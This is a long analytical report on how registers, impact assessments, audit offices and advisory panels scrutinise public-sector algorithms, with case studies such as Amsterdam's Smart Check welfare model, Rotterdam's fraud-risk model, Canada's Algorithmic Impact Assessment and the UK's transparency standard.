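According to the Government Digital Service's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub*, the standard is compulsory for all government departments, and for arm's-length bodies (public organisations that run at some distance from ministers) that deliver frontline services or deal directly with the public. They must register a tool if it significantly influences decisions that affect the public, or if members of the public use it directly. Tools that only help with internal work are generally exempt. Departments can also leave out sensitive information, on much the same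 grounds as they can refuse a freedom of information request.

These rules leave out many of the bodies that lay committees scrutinise. Police forces do not have to publish, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which is responsible for the standard, lists only two police records in its *Response* to a freedom of information request. Councils are only encouraged to take part. In June 2026, *Algorithmic transparency records*, the government's search page for the register, listed 37 organisations, nine of them councils. Havering, Lewisham, Oxford, Middlesbrough and Bromsgrove were not among them, so the register would not have helped councillors there find out what their own officers were using.

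The definition of a tool causes another problem. The current guidance, *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS*, covers products that use "complex algorithms". About a tenth of the registered tools are rule-based, so departments sometimes register simple ones. But an official who saw Robodebt's income averaging as ordinary arithmetic could honestly have concluded that it did not count.

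The European Union's public database of high-risk AI systems may have a larger gap. The AI Act requires the database, but European Commission guidelines give linear and logistic regression, two standard statistical methods, as examples of systems that are not AI. A risk score built with either method could therefore stay out of the database however many people it flagged. Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato (2026) add in *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* that systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a section that the public cannot see. The people these systems affect have some of the weakest means of raising an alarm themselves.

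### UK compliance since 2023

The National Audit Office surveyed government bodies in autumn 2023, when the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard was still voluntary. Its report, *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024), found that they had already put 74 uses of AI into operation. Of the 32 bodies with AI in use, eight said they always or usually complied with the standard, and 12 said they never did. In February 2024 the government announced that it would make the standard compulsory for departments.

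| Date | Published records |
|---|---|
| Spring 2024 | About 6 |
| January 2025 | 33 |
| May 2025 | 59 |
| April 2026 | 125 |
| Summer 2026 | 133 |

The first figure follows from the Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), which reports that 53 of the 59 records in May 2025 dated from the previous 12 months.

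In *Use of AI in Government* (March 2025), the MPs on the Public Accounts Committee criticised the slow start, a total of 33 records, and asked DSIT to report on departments' compliance within six months. DSIT's top official wrote to the committee on 18 November, nearly eight months later. The government also met its own target for the end of 2025, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article about the standard.

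The committee may have helped to speed things up, but it was not the only cause. The compulsory rule was a year old by then, and DSIT told the MPs during the inquiry that the pace had already increased.

The target also required departments to publish records only for tools they had identified themselves by March 2025, and it did not cover the public bodies attached to them. Nobody knows how many tools they overlooked. When an MP asked in January 2026 how many AI tools central government was using, Murray (2026) replied for the government in *Government Departments* the following month that no single reporting system counted them all. The 133 records could be nearly everything that should be on the register or a small part of it.

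Comparing the register with another list can help identify missing records. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) compared it with the 135 UK entries in Public Sector Tech Watch, a European inventory, and could confirm only six matches. The other 129 are not necessarily missing from the register, because the two lists have different scopes and may describe the same tool under different names. But a parliamentary committee could, without any technical knowledge, send the 129 to the departments concerned and ask which of them should have a record.

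The government has one way to enforce the standard. When a team asks for money for a tool the standard covers, it must commit to publishing a record before it receives the funds, Murray explained. This should catch expensive new projects, but it is less likely to catch a scoring feature added in an update to software a department already pays for.

China's register has much more legal force. Companies there must register public-facing AI services with regulators, and operating without a registration number is illegal. Pi and colleagues counted 5,822 registered algorithms by November 2025. But the public sees only brief summaries, which the regulator releases in batches as Word documents, and it is unclear whether officials can check the technical material that companies submit in private. The UK's system gives outsiders more to scrutinise but gives regulators less power to stop a service.

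### Empty fields in the Dutch register

The Dutch national register opened in December 2022 and held 1,507 records by summer 2026, more than 11 times as many as the UK's. Registration is voluntary, and many entries come from municipalities. Esther Nieuwenhuizen, who studied the register in 2024, found that more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing. Only 5% of entries included an assessment of the system's effects on fundamental rights, according to Peljto and colleagues' summary of her findings.

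Amsterdam is one of the more diligent contributors, since it began publishing its own register in 2020, before the national one existed. The entries of the Municipality of Amsterdam in the national register have a field for impact assessments. Of 55 entries that the city last changed in September 2025, it had labelled 30 as "impactful algorithms", and the assessment field was empty in ten of those. Six of the ten were out of use. The other four were still running:

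- a system that recognises whether someone can cycle independently
- a face-comparison tool that looks for impostors when people register
- a tool that deals with speeding boats on the canals
- image recognition for collecting a tax on advertising

When a field is empty, officials may have assessed the system without recording it. This is quite likely for face comparison, because European privacy law is strict about biometric data. But a reader can't tell whether they did. One of the ten entries, for a tool that detects waste on the street, is labelled "impactful", but its description begins "This algorithm has a low impact".

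A city councillor who knows nothing about image recognition could use this list to ask for the assessment of each of the four running systems. The council would then find out whether the city has these documents, and the city could publish any it has. Peljto and colleagues describe an expert survey of 34 registers in the EU that recommended requiring organisations to explain why information is absent, which would answer the councillor's question in advance.

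In 2022, Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen criticised the early Amsterdam and Helsinki registers for covering largely uncontroversial uses and leaving out sensitive ones such as welfare fraud detection and predictive policing. They called the result "ethics theater", because a list of harmless tools can make residents think somebody is overseeing the dangerous ones. Amsterdam's register has since become more open about sensitive uses. It includes tools for finding illegal holiday lets and illegal subletting, and it still lists the city's welfare model, marked "out of use". Cath and Jansen's objection still applies to municipalities that have registered nothing, or only harmless tools.

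### Who uses registers

Nieuwenhuizen asked oversight authorities and campaign groups in the Netherlands about the register, and they told her its information was of limited use. She concluded that governments should write registers for these intermediaries if they want outsiders to hold them to account. Ordinary residents are unlikely to browse a list of 1,507 algorithms, but an ombudsman investigating late benefit payments might search it for any that score benefit claims.

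Some outsiders have used published records. Amnesty International UK drew on the UK register for its 2025 report on police algorithms, which also revealed that the police had put DARAT on hold. The register gave the researchers a starting point, but they had to find out for themselves what had happened to the tool. Amnesty is a campaign group with its own researchers, and a council committee with one support officer would find the same work much harder.

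A record is more useful if it covers what officials do with a tool's results. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) examines Canada's first federal register, published in November 2025 with 409 systems, 86% of them for internal use. The entries described technical capabilities and efficiency at length but gave little information on how free staff were to depart from a result, what training they received or how uncertain the results were. A committee needs those facts to judge a claim that a person makes the final decision.

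Since February 2025, Australia has instead required each federal agency to publish a statement about its use of AI. A year later, ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reported that many agencies' statements were hard to find or not very informative.

Even a register entry with little detail can also help councillors by giving them a named system to add to their list of topics. They can then use their right to documents to request the business case, the test results and the supplier's contract. The entry would be useful mostly because of these later requests. But most English councils have published no entries, so their councillors cannot use registers in this way.

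### The Spanish court and the BOSCO source code

Officials decide what to write in a register entry. In September 2025, Spain's Supreme Court ruled that the government had to give access to the source code of a program called BOSCO, not just a description of it.

Electricity companies use BOSCO to check whether customers qualify for a discount for poor and vulnerable households. The program applies fixed rules and uses no machine learning. Civio, a Spanish foundation that does journalism and campaigns for open government, found that it was rejecting people who appeared to qualify, and asked for the code in 2018. The government refused, citing intellectual property and security. Two lower courts sided with the government before the Supreme Court ruled for Civio.

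Code is especially revealing for this type of system. A register entry might correctly describe BOSCO as checking a household's income and size against the legal criteria, yet readers could not tell from it that the program had misapplied one of them. With the code, a programmer and a welfare lawyer could compare each step with the law. Publishing the code would have added little for Robodebt, whose rule critics already understood. It would also add little for a trained model, where test results matter more than the program that produced the model.

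Civio first suspected a flaw because of people who had lost out, then went to court for the code to prove it. The case took seven years, and people whom the program wrongly refused had to pay full price meanwhile. Very few lay scrutiny bodies would litigate for so long, but the ruling can still help them, because it makes it harder for Spanish officials to tell a committee that code is inherently secret.

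### How Canada turns answers into duties

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment has consequences built into it. The federal government's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which dates from 2019, requires departments to complete the assessment for systems that make administrative decisions or help officials to make them. The process has four steps:

1. The department fills in a questionnaire, which had about 80 questions in 2023. Some concern risk, such as how long the effects of a decision last. Others concern safeguards, such as whether there is a documented process for testing the data for bias.
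2. The answers earn points, which produce one score for risk and another for how well the department manages it, as *A Review of the Role of Causality in Developing Trustworthy AI Systems* (2023) explains.
3. If the department earns at least 80% of the points available for safeguards, the tool takes 15% off its risk score.
4. The final risk score, as a percentage of the maximum, puts the system at one of four levels.

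| Level | Final risk score | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% | Basic duties, such as explaining common decisions |
| II | 26–50% | Review by at least one outside expert or group |
| III | 51–75% | The same, plus a human makes the final decision and the department's head approves the system |
| IV | 76–100% | At least two reviews, a human makes the final decision, and ministers on the Treasury Board approve the system |

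Suppose a benefits system scores 55% for risk, which puts it at level III. If the department earns 79% of the safeguard points, the system stays at level III. If it earns 80%, the deduction lowers the system to level II, and the department no longer needs a human to make the final decision.

A team that is a few points short therefore has a strong incentive to raise its score. It may do so by setting up a proper appeals process, which would be a real improvement, or by interpreting one of the questions generously. The score doesn't show which happened, because the department answers the questions about itself and earns points for having a process for testing bias, whatever the tests find. Replacing one safeguard with others may be reasonable if the others work well, but a parliamentary committee should know when a department has done this. Members could ask for the score before the deduction.

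Publication makes such questions possible. Departments have to publish the results on the government's open data website, according to *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023). Amendments in 2023 required them to publish the assessment and the expert review's findings before launching a system, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). This timing is better than in most English scrutiny, where committees often receive a report about a tool that staff are already using. The questionnaire also suits lay readers, because many answers are yes or no, and an MP can ask an official to justify a "yes".

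It is hard to tell how well departments comply, because the federal register has no field for risks or outside evaluation. A reader cannot see from an entry whether a system needed an assessment or which impact level it received. Many of the 409 systems probably needed none, because they do not help to make decisions about anyone. An auditor could look for a published assessment of each of the others. The Canadian government could make this search unnecessary by adding the impact level to every entry, or "not required" with a reason.

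### The Dutch human rights assessment

The Netherlands has an assessment that relies on discussion and produces no score. Researchers at Utrecht University wrote the Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes ("human rights and algorithms"), or IAMA, for the interior ministry in 2021. A group, which should include lawyers, data specialists and the managers who want the system, discusses why the organisation wants an algorithm, what data and method it will use, and what staff will do with the output.

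For each fundamental right that the system might affect, the group then asks how serious the interference would be, whether the system would achieve its purpose, whether a less intrusive method would work and, if not, whether the benefit outweighs the harm. Judges ask much the same questions in human rights cases, and the court in The Hague weighed similar ones when it struck down the legislation for SyRI, the Dutch system for detecting benefit fraud.

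A lay committee could follow a written record of this discussion more easily than a bias test, and could disagree with it. But no answer triggers a duty, so a team can write that a system would seriously interfere with privacy, decide that the benefits justify it, and carry on. In 2022 the lower house of the Dutch parliament passed a motion asking the government to make a human rights assessment compulsory before officials use algorithms to evaluate people or make decisions about them. The motion was not binding, and such assessments remain uncommon. Only three of the 55 Amsterdam entries list an IAMA, although others list a privacy assessment or the city's own ethical guide.

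### GeoMatch

The Dutch asylum reception agency, COA, has been testing an algorithm called GeoMatch to decide where refugees with a residence permit will live, based on estimates of their chances of finding work in different regions. Utrecht University's *COA uses algorithm to place status holders across the country* describes the work of four academics who studied the system with journalists from the investigative outlet Follow the Money.

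Confidential documents obtained from COA include independent bodies' assessments of data protection and AI risks. One report warned that some of the variables clearly related to ethnicity and that "This creates a high risk of discrimination." COA went ahead with the pilot anyway and intends to use the system on a large scale.

According to the researchers, whether someone is Syrian, Somali or Kurdish affects the result, while education and work experience matter little. They also object to how the system allocates places. A refugee might have her best prospects in one region but lose the place there to someone whose estimated chances are slightly higher. People with weaker prospects then end up in regions with fewer jobs, which widens the gap between regions. In families, the model focuses on the person most likely to find work, who the researchers say is usually the man.

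This account comes from critics who want the experiments to stop, and the article does not include a reply from COA. A warning of high risk is not proof of discrimination. A pilot could be a reasonable way to find out whether the system discriminates, provided that the agency compares results for different ethnic groups with those of people it placed in the ordinary way. Removing the variables might not help much. The Dutch tax authority's childcare model still selected foreign parents disproportionately after officials removed the question about nationality.

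GeoMatch is nevertheless strong evidence against relying on assessments alone. The assessors identified the problem early and described it plainly, but they had no power to stop the pilot. Their reports were confidential, so nobody with an interest in the outcome could act on them. Councillors in the towns that house these refugees would have understood the sentence about ethnicity. Under Canadian rules, COA would have had to publish the assessment before launch. That might not have stopped the pilot, but the agency would have had to defend its decision while it was still easy to change.

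### Box-ticking or quiet deterrence?

Much of this evidence supports the charge that registers and assessments are box-ticking exercises. Organisations write about themselves, leave fields empty and forget to update entries, and COA carried on despite a clear warning. An official document can also do harm if people trust it too much. Australian ministers used the Ombudsman's 2017 report to defend Robodebt, and a minister could use a neat register entry the same way.

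Defenders reply that outsiders see only the projects that went ahead. A manager who has to name the legal basis for a scoring tool may realise that there isn't one and drop the idea, which will then never appear in a register. Nieuwenhuizen found some support for this in the Netherlands, where registering a system made civil servants think about whether it was justified, what law allowed it and how they were managing the risks. She called the register a "meaningful box-ticking exercise". Peljto and colleagues conclude from the wider research that registers work better as tools for an organisation's own staff than as a way for the public to hold it to account.

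*Assessing AI Impact Assessments* also found early signs, in a classroom experiment with a few dozen students, that completing assessment forms for AI systems changed how the students saw the risks. But the students were taking an ethics course and did not face budget limits, deadlines or pressure from a minister, so officials may respond differently.

The defence is plausible, but most of the evidence for it concerns what people think, which is weak evidence that outcomes change. COA's staff presumably thought about discrimination too, since they had it in writing. Even if assessments do lead officials to drop bad projects, the reason may be the organisation's own lawyers rather than outside scrutiny. Publication would have to have an effect of its own, probably as call-in does, by making officials wonder who might read the document.

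Several kinds of evidence could settle how often this happens:

- **Earlier drafts.** If a Canadian department's first assessment came out at level III and its final one at level II, the two versions would show whether the team had changed the system or only its answers.
- **The spread of scores.** If many Canadian systems scored just under 50% and very few just over, the threshold would be influencing departments. The drafts would then show whether it was influencing their designs or their form-filling.
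- **Projects that never launched.** Das and Guha found that only 0.3% of the records that gave a stage of development described a planned system, so registers rarely capture an idea before somebody builds it. Governments could require an entry at the planning stage and a reason when a project ends. This would also improve on counts of cancelled systems that depend on press coverage.
- **A staggered start.** The UK introduced its compulsory standard in phases from March 2024. Researchers could compare how many projects departments altered or dropped before and after their own start date, using the departments that joined later as a comparison.

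All of these depend on records that departments keep, or could keep, but seldom publish. The Government Digital Service announced in May 2025 that it would assess the impact of the UK standard over the following year, including whether existing records had achieved their purpose. Asking each department which tools it changed or abandoned while preparing a record would be far more informative than counting website visits, though counting visits would be easier. A parliamentary committee could ask any department the same question now.

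## Independent advisers: panels, audit offices and ethics committees

Officials who fill in a register entry or an impact assessment are usually describing a system they want to keep. An independent adviser, a person or body with relevant expertise from outside the organisation, has less reason to describe the system favourably. Amsterdam consulted several kinds of adviser about one risk score and they disagreed, so the case helps show whose advice a city follows.

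### What Amsterdam wanted from Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reads the application and can refer it to investigators if something looks wrong. The investigators may ask for bank records, call the applicant in or visit their home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which republishes an investigation by MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw*.

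In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check (Slimme Check in Dutch), a trained model that would take over the caseworker's first reading. It gave each application a risk score, and those scoring above 0.56 went to investigators. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more real errors. One internal document projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection.

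Officials took far more care than those behind the Dutch childcare model. They chose an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that shows how much each factor added to a score. The final version used 15 factors, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. But the city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations, so, like the childcare model, it could reproduce officials' mistakes.

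### The panel that said no

Amsterdam's Participation Council, a panel of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, advised the city on welfare. At the end of 2021 the Smart Check team briefed the panel on the model's purpose, the data and factors it used, and the team's analysis of bias. Two more meetings followed. In March 2022 the panel advised the city to stop.

openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research website, lists the panel's reasons. Members thought it discriminatory to treat someone's year of birth as a sign of fraud. They objected to the city using algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control. They also thought it disproportionate to process everybody's data to catch a small number of irregular applications. Their letter put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3%.

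The city removed age and some other factors, reduced the total number and carried on. The panel stopped working with the team. Paul de Koning, a consultant who later managed the pilot, thought the members would never have agreed, because there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefits system.

Meanwhile the city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte had all approved the project. They probably answered narrower questions, such as whether the city was handling data lawfully, while the panel asked whether the project was worth doing at all. The panel's members did not need to understand boosting machines to argue that a 3% fraud rate was too low to justify scoring every applicant.

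### Four ways to count unfairness

Two months after the panel's letter, the team tested the model on almost a year of recent applications. Investigators rechecked the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely than women to be wrongly flagged.

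Whether a model counts as biased depends on what one measures. Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures for this first version.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Other applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group that it wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of blameless applicants that it wrongly flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of its flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

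The model treated foreign applicants worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants worse on the last, where a flag against a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. As in the COMPAS dispute, the measures conflict, so narrowing the gap on one generally widens it on another.

The city chose the second measure because it wanted every group to bear an equal burden of wrongful investigations. That is a reasonable but political choice, and officials made it. City councillors heard about Smart Check only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to begin. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, thought the council was "being informed" rather than asked.

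To fix the bias, the team changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applications that had deserved investigation, it gave less weight to those from people with non-Western nationalities and more to those from people with Western ones. It did the reverse for applications that had not deserved it. On the city's chosen measure, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. But the gap in the share of wrong flags grew, and so did the disadvantage for full-time parents, whom the team had not tried to help.

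Hans de Zwart, a former gym teacher who had led the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, predicted this kind of problem. He had been advising the city informally on its AI for nearly two years when he saw the Smart Check plan in February 2023. He wrote to officials that correcting the model for migrants as a whole could still leave it unfair to migrant women, or to those in certain postcodes, and that such biases would be hard to detect. The panel had objected to the project in principle, and De Zwart could also explain why the technical remedy would not guarantee fairness.

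### Two accounts of the pilot

Smart Check handled nearly 1,600 real applications in the spring and summer of 2023. The city and the journalists described the results very differently.

| | City's account | Journalists' analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Investigations | No figure | Increased, although the aim was to reduce them |
| Finding applications that deserved investigation | The model seemed better than the old method | Barely any change |
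| False positives | Fell | Women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals more likely than others |
| Bias | Inconclusive | Reappeared, mostly against the opposite groups |

The first three rows are hard to reconcile. More investigations with the same success rate must produce more false positives. If half of the investigated applications turn out to be fine, for example, 100 investigations produce 50 false positives and 120 produce 60. The two accounts therefore cannot both be right unless they use different baselines for the pilot.

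That is quite possible, because there was no proper comparison. MIT Technology Review reported that a caseworker reviewed the same applications as the model. Lighthouse Reports, its partner in the investigation, states that the model fully replaced the old screening, so nobody could compare the two side by side. Lighthouse's account fits better with the city's description, in which staff checked applications after the model had labelled them. The city may therefore have compared the pilot with an earlier period, when different people were applying.

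The journalists' account of performance is more convincing. They explain that more than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people, so a threshold that suited the training data was far too low for ordinary applicants. Their figures came from tests that the city ran for them on the real data, though the city could not reproduce some of its own earlier results exactly.

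The two accounts of bias are closer than they look. If the model wrongly flagged 44 women and 36 men in a pilot with equal numbers of each, the gap would be 22%, but chance could easily produce it. "Inconclusive" may therefore have been an honest description of a small sample. De Koning told the journalists that the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating, and he wanted about 12 more months to test it.

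A councillor who knew no statistics could have prevented much of this confusion by asking, before the pilot, what the city would compare the results with. If caseworkers had screened every application without seeing the model's label, the city could have answered the question about performance directly.

### Whose advice mattered in Amsterdam

In early November 2023 de Zwart formally recommended that the city and the council end the project. He argued that it carried an inevitable risk of automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown it was useful enough to justify that risk. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs (a member of the city's executive), stopped the project because he could not be certain of preventing discrimination.

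The council became involved afterwards, when a committee received the evaluation in February 2024. The parties GroenLinks and D66 asked for a technical session on how the model worked and how to judge bias. After that session in March, the council agreed on 17 April to stop. Its members were able to disagree with the alderman, but they did not have to overrule anybody.

In its account, the city gives much of the credit to the panel and the council. But the order of events suggests that the pilot's results mattered most, since the panel had asked for a halt 20 months earlier and the city had gone ahead. De Zwart's advice came when the results were already bad. It may have made the decision easier, and the alderman's reason closely resembles one of De Zwart's.

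Fear of the council probably mattered more than anything the council did. Groot Wassink later said that if he had continued with a biased model, some parties "would have rightly criticized me about that". The team's request for another year of testing would have struggled to win support because a panel of benefit recipients had already objected in writing. The panel did have one clear effect, as the city altered the model in response to its advice.

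Stopping Smart Check did not make the screening fair. When the team tested its caseworkers in the same way, it found they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the same groups the model disadvantaged in the pilot. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called the decision "a bit like no decision", because the city returned to a process with its own bias. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council replied that her group had always said the old process was discriminatory too. The city promised a report on human bias and has postponed it several times.

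Councillors never learned exactly what the project had cost. The city gave the journalists an estimate of about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The Algorithm Register's entry for the abandoned system, *Researchworthiness*, still includes the claim that the model judges applications better than staff do. The city discontinued the Participation Council from 2024.

### Rotterdam's audit office

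Amsterdam's advisers saw the model before the city used it on real applicants. But when Rotterdam's audit office (Rekenkamer Rotterdam) reported on that city's trained model in April 2021, the model had been choosing welfare recipients for investigation since 2017. The office is independent of the city's executive and explains its findings to the council.

The consultancy Accenture supplied the model, and the city took over its development in 2018. It scored about 30,000 people on 315 factors, including caseworkers' comments on a person's appearance. The city ranked everyone by score and sent roughly the top 1,000 for investigation each year.

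The auditors looked at how the city managed its algorithms in general and used the welfare model as an example. They examined who was responsible for it, what the city had recorded about its ethical choices, and which variables it used. Rekenkamer Rotterdam's *gekleurde technologie* ("Coloured technology") contains several criticisms that a council committee could have made without a statistician:

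- The city had no complete list of its algorithms, and nobody had overall responsibility for them.
- It did not check whether an algorithm worked better than the method it replaced.
- It could not show how it had made ethical choices about the welfare model.
- Recipients could not find out what part the model had played in their invitation to an interview.

The auditors also warned that the model might be biased, for example because it used poor literacy as a factor. Many people who read Dutch badly are migrants, so the factor can stand in for ethnicity. The executive accepted all six of the office's recommendations.

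A few days after the report appeared, FNV en Platform Burgerrechten (2021), a trade union federation and a civil rights group, urged the council to halt algorithmic profiling until the city knew whether and how it could do this lawfully. The city put the model on hold in the middle of that year, before the auditors explained their report to a council committee in September.

Accounts differ on how far the audit caused the pause. Pulitzer Center's *This Algorithm Could Ruin Your Life* (2023), originally a WIRED article, links the pause to the auditors' report. The city told Lighthouse Reports that its own tests had found bias it could not remove after changing the factors four times. Both may be true, since the city already had a reason to stop before the audit, and the public report made it awkward to continue. The dates and the reporting make this one of the better examples of scrutiny changing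 what happened to a system, though four years of investigations had already taken place.

### What journalists found inside the Rotterdam model

Two years after the auditors identified a risk of bias, journalists at Lighthouse Reports and WIRED measured it. They obtained the model, its code and much of its training data. The city had sent them the data by mistake, in an HTML file of charts that contained the underlying records without names or addresses.

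Their main experiment was simple. They made two copies of the data, changed one characteristic for everybody, and compared the scores. If every person in one copy is a woman and every person in the other is a man, any difference must come from how the model treats gender. With this method they found:

- People with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely to be in the high-risk group as people with good Dutch.
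- Women were 1.25 times as likely to be there as men.
- A migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be there as a single Dutch man.

The journalists also found a fault in the training data that any councillor could understand. Age influenced the risk score more than any other factor, and being young raised it. But only 52 of the 12,707 people in the training data were under 27, whereas a representative sample would have included about 880.

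The city's own evaluation had found the model 50% better at predicting fraud than random selection. Random checks found some irregularity, deliberate or not, in about 21% of cases. If "50% better" means finding 1.5 times as many cases, about 32 of every 100 people flagged had broken a rule and 68 had not. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher whom the journalists consulted, described the performance as "essentially random guessing". That seems slightly harsh, since the model did better than random selection, but 32 cases is a poor result for questioning 68 people who had done nothing wrong.

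The journalists' reconstruction could show that women scored higher, but not whether women broke the rules more or less often than men, because the city did not share which people in the training data had committed fraud. The journalists also found that the city had written code to check whether some groups were over-represented among high scores, and the city confirmed that nobody had used it. An auditor or a councillor could have asked for the result of that check in any year from 2017.

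So much is known about Rotterdam partly because the city was unusually open. Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) describes more than 100 information requests in a dozen countries. Of the dozens of cities the journalists contacted, only Rotterdam shared its code. Cities that refused may have worse models but have received far less criticism.

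Lay bodies can now get help judging which factors a model should use. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit that gives non-binding ethical advice, has published a list of variables it thinks cities should not use for profiling people, including postcode, gender, poor literacy, number of children, visits to a psychologist, assertiveness and professional appearance. Several of these resemble variables that Rotterdam used. A committee could compare the list with a model's factors in an afternoon.

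### Rotterdam's algorithm council

Rotterdam's executive hired the consultancy Berenschot to design better controls. The resulting plan, *Governance voor de verantwoorde toepassing van hoog-risico-algoritmen in de gemeente Rotterdam* (Wierenga, Verbeek and Al-Saqaff, 2021), classed an algorithm as high-risk if the answer to any of three questions was yes or uncertain. Is it impossible to explain fully and briefly to an average resident? Does the city act on its result without a human judging it first? Could one imagine it leading to an unjust action? A committee could put all three questions to an official, and for Robodebt the answer to at least the last would have been yes.

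The plan also proposed an advisory board, which started in August 2022 with five academics from fields including law, ethics and computer science. Gemeente Rotterdam's *Jaarverslag Algoritmeadviesraad 2022-2023* (2024), the board's first annual report, records four regular meetings and 42 pieces of advice, of which the city declined to follow one. The rejected advice was to consider early in a project how an algorithm could promote public values, as well as what harm it might do. The city replied that this was a matter for politicians.

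The city followed 41 of the board's 42 recommendations by its own count, but much of the advice was easy to accept, such as a flowchart of procedures, better training and less reliance on a single expert. The board did not use any of the 42 to call for stopping a particular system. Its members acknowledged this and warned against mistaking them for a supervisory body.

The board also had few resources. Its members received €11,907.66 in fees between them for about 16 months, and they did little preparation. When the city asked how to test a welfare algorithm for bias using artificial data, they replied that they lacked the expertise to judge the data. They did not address the legal questions because their lawyer was ill. They deserve credit for admitting this, but a councillor who heard that "the algorithm council looked at it" might assume a much more thorough examination.

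The board did tell the city that bias can never be ruled out completely, so accepting some risk of it is a political choice. The audit office reached much the same view in a second report in 2024, which the council had requested. According to Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI*, the auditors found more than 60 possibly risky algorithms, while the city's register that September listed 20 in total. They called internal supervision weak and objected that officials were still making choices that belonged to politicians. The city had also not kept its promise to involve residents.

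This time the auditors were partly criticising councillors, who had let others decide. The alderman responded by offering councillors a guided session to rank the city's values, in place of a policy paper he had promised. He based his proposal on an existing code for digital government. The city disclosed in Gemeente Rotterdam's *Afdoeningsvoorstel toezegging wethouder Struijvenberg over Rapport Rekenkamer Rotterdam kleur bekennen* (2024) that the chair of the algorithm council had co-written the code, and there is no sign that this influenced the choice improperly. But the field has few experts, and the people who write the rules often end up advising on them.

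Residents had more to offer than either body used. In *The Digital Welfare State*, Kersing describes a Rotterdam committee meeting in December 2021 at which five welfare recipients spoke about their treatment. One of them, Mrs Ceylan, asked for complete access to everything the city recorded about her. She had noticed from experience that people could not see how the city judged them, which the auditors had also found in the files.

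### The national audit of nine algorithms

Rotterdam's auditors examined one model closely, while the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer), which checks the national government's spending and performance, tried to compare several. Its 2021 report, *Aandacht voor algoritmes*, set out a testing framework covering management, the model and its data, privacy, computer security and ethics. The court tried the framework on three algorithms for that report, then applied it to nine for *Algoritmes getoetst* in 2022. It deliberately included simple algorithms among the nine, because they can affect people just as much as advanced ones.

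Three of the nine algorithms met all the basic requirements. Failures among the other six included poor control over who could change a system and no check for bias. The police's system for predicting where crime would happen was one of those not checked for bias.

This audit has two advantages over the other kinds of advice. The auditors chose which systems to examine, so a department could not keep a bad one off the agenda. They also used the same tests each time, so members of parliament could compare the results. An MP does not need to understand the algorithms to ask a minister when the six non-compliant systems will comply.

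But meeting the basic requirements does not show that a system is worth using. Amsterdam used the same framework when it built Smart Check, and the model still failed to reduce investigations. Staff also do not always follow the rules they have. Rekenkamer Utrecht's *Publiekssamenvatting rekenkamerrapport 'Verantwoord omgaan met algoritmes'* (2025) reports this of Utrecht's own rules for algorithms, so it is not always clear whether staff there have done enough to reduce the risks.

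### Police ethics committees and resident boards

Standing committees can advise on a system before it causes harm if someone brings it to them, while audit offices usually get involved later. In Groningen, the city's ethics committee on data and technology judged that the planned use of generative AI conflicted with the city's statement of values.

West Midlands Police and the region's elected police and crime commissioner set up a data ethics committee in 2019. Its members include academics and lawyers, it publishes its minutes, and its advice does not bind the force. In 2020 it considered a model trained to predict who would commit their first serious offence with a gun or knife within two years. The developers had found a coding error that made the model look far more accurate than it was. The committee unanimously refused to support the project in that form, and police never used the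 model in their operations.

The developers found the error themselves, but the committee made it harder to continue despite it. This is useful because, in many of the other cases, officials who learned of a fault did not have to report it to anyone. The committee's weakness, as the Copilot error suggests, is that it reviews only the projects it receives.

Marion Oswald, the legal academic who chaired the committee, has also led research into its work. This gives the researchers unusually good access, but also an interest in finding that the committee made a difference. The committee's minutes help outsiders check the findings. A police and crime commissioner could make this easier by publishing what the committee advised on each proposal and what the force then did.

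Oakland, in California, gives residents a more formal role. The mayor and city councillors appoint the nine members of its Privacy Advisory Commission. Under a 2018 city law, a department that wants surveillance technology must first send the commission an impact report and a draft policy on how it will use the technology. The commission makes a recommendation, and the elected council then votes in public. Departments must also report every year on how they have used the approved technology. In 2019 the council banned the city's use of facial recognition, with the commission's support.

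The Oakland commission can't stop anything by itself, and neither can Amsterdam's Participation Council. Amsterdam's panel advised the team that was building the model, and councillors heard about the project a year later. In Oakland, the people who vote must see the commission's advice first, though they can reject it. Some commissioners have relevant professional experience, so Oakland's case doesn't show what a random group of residents could do.

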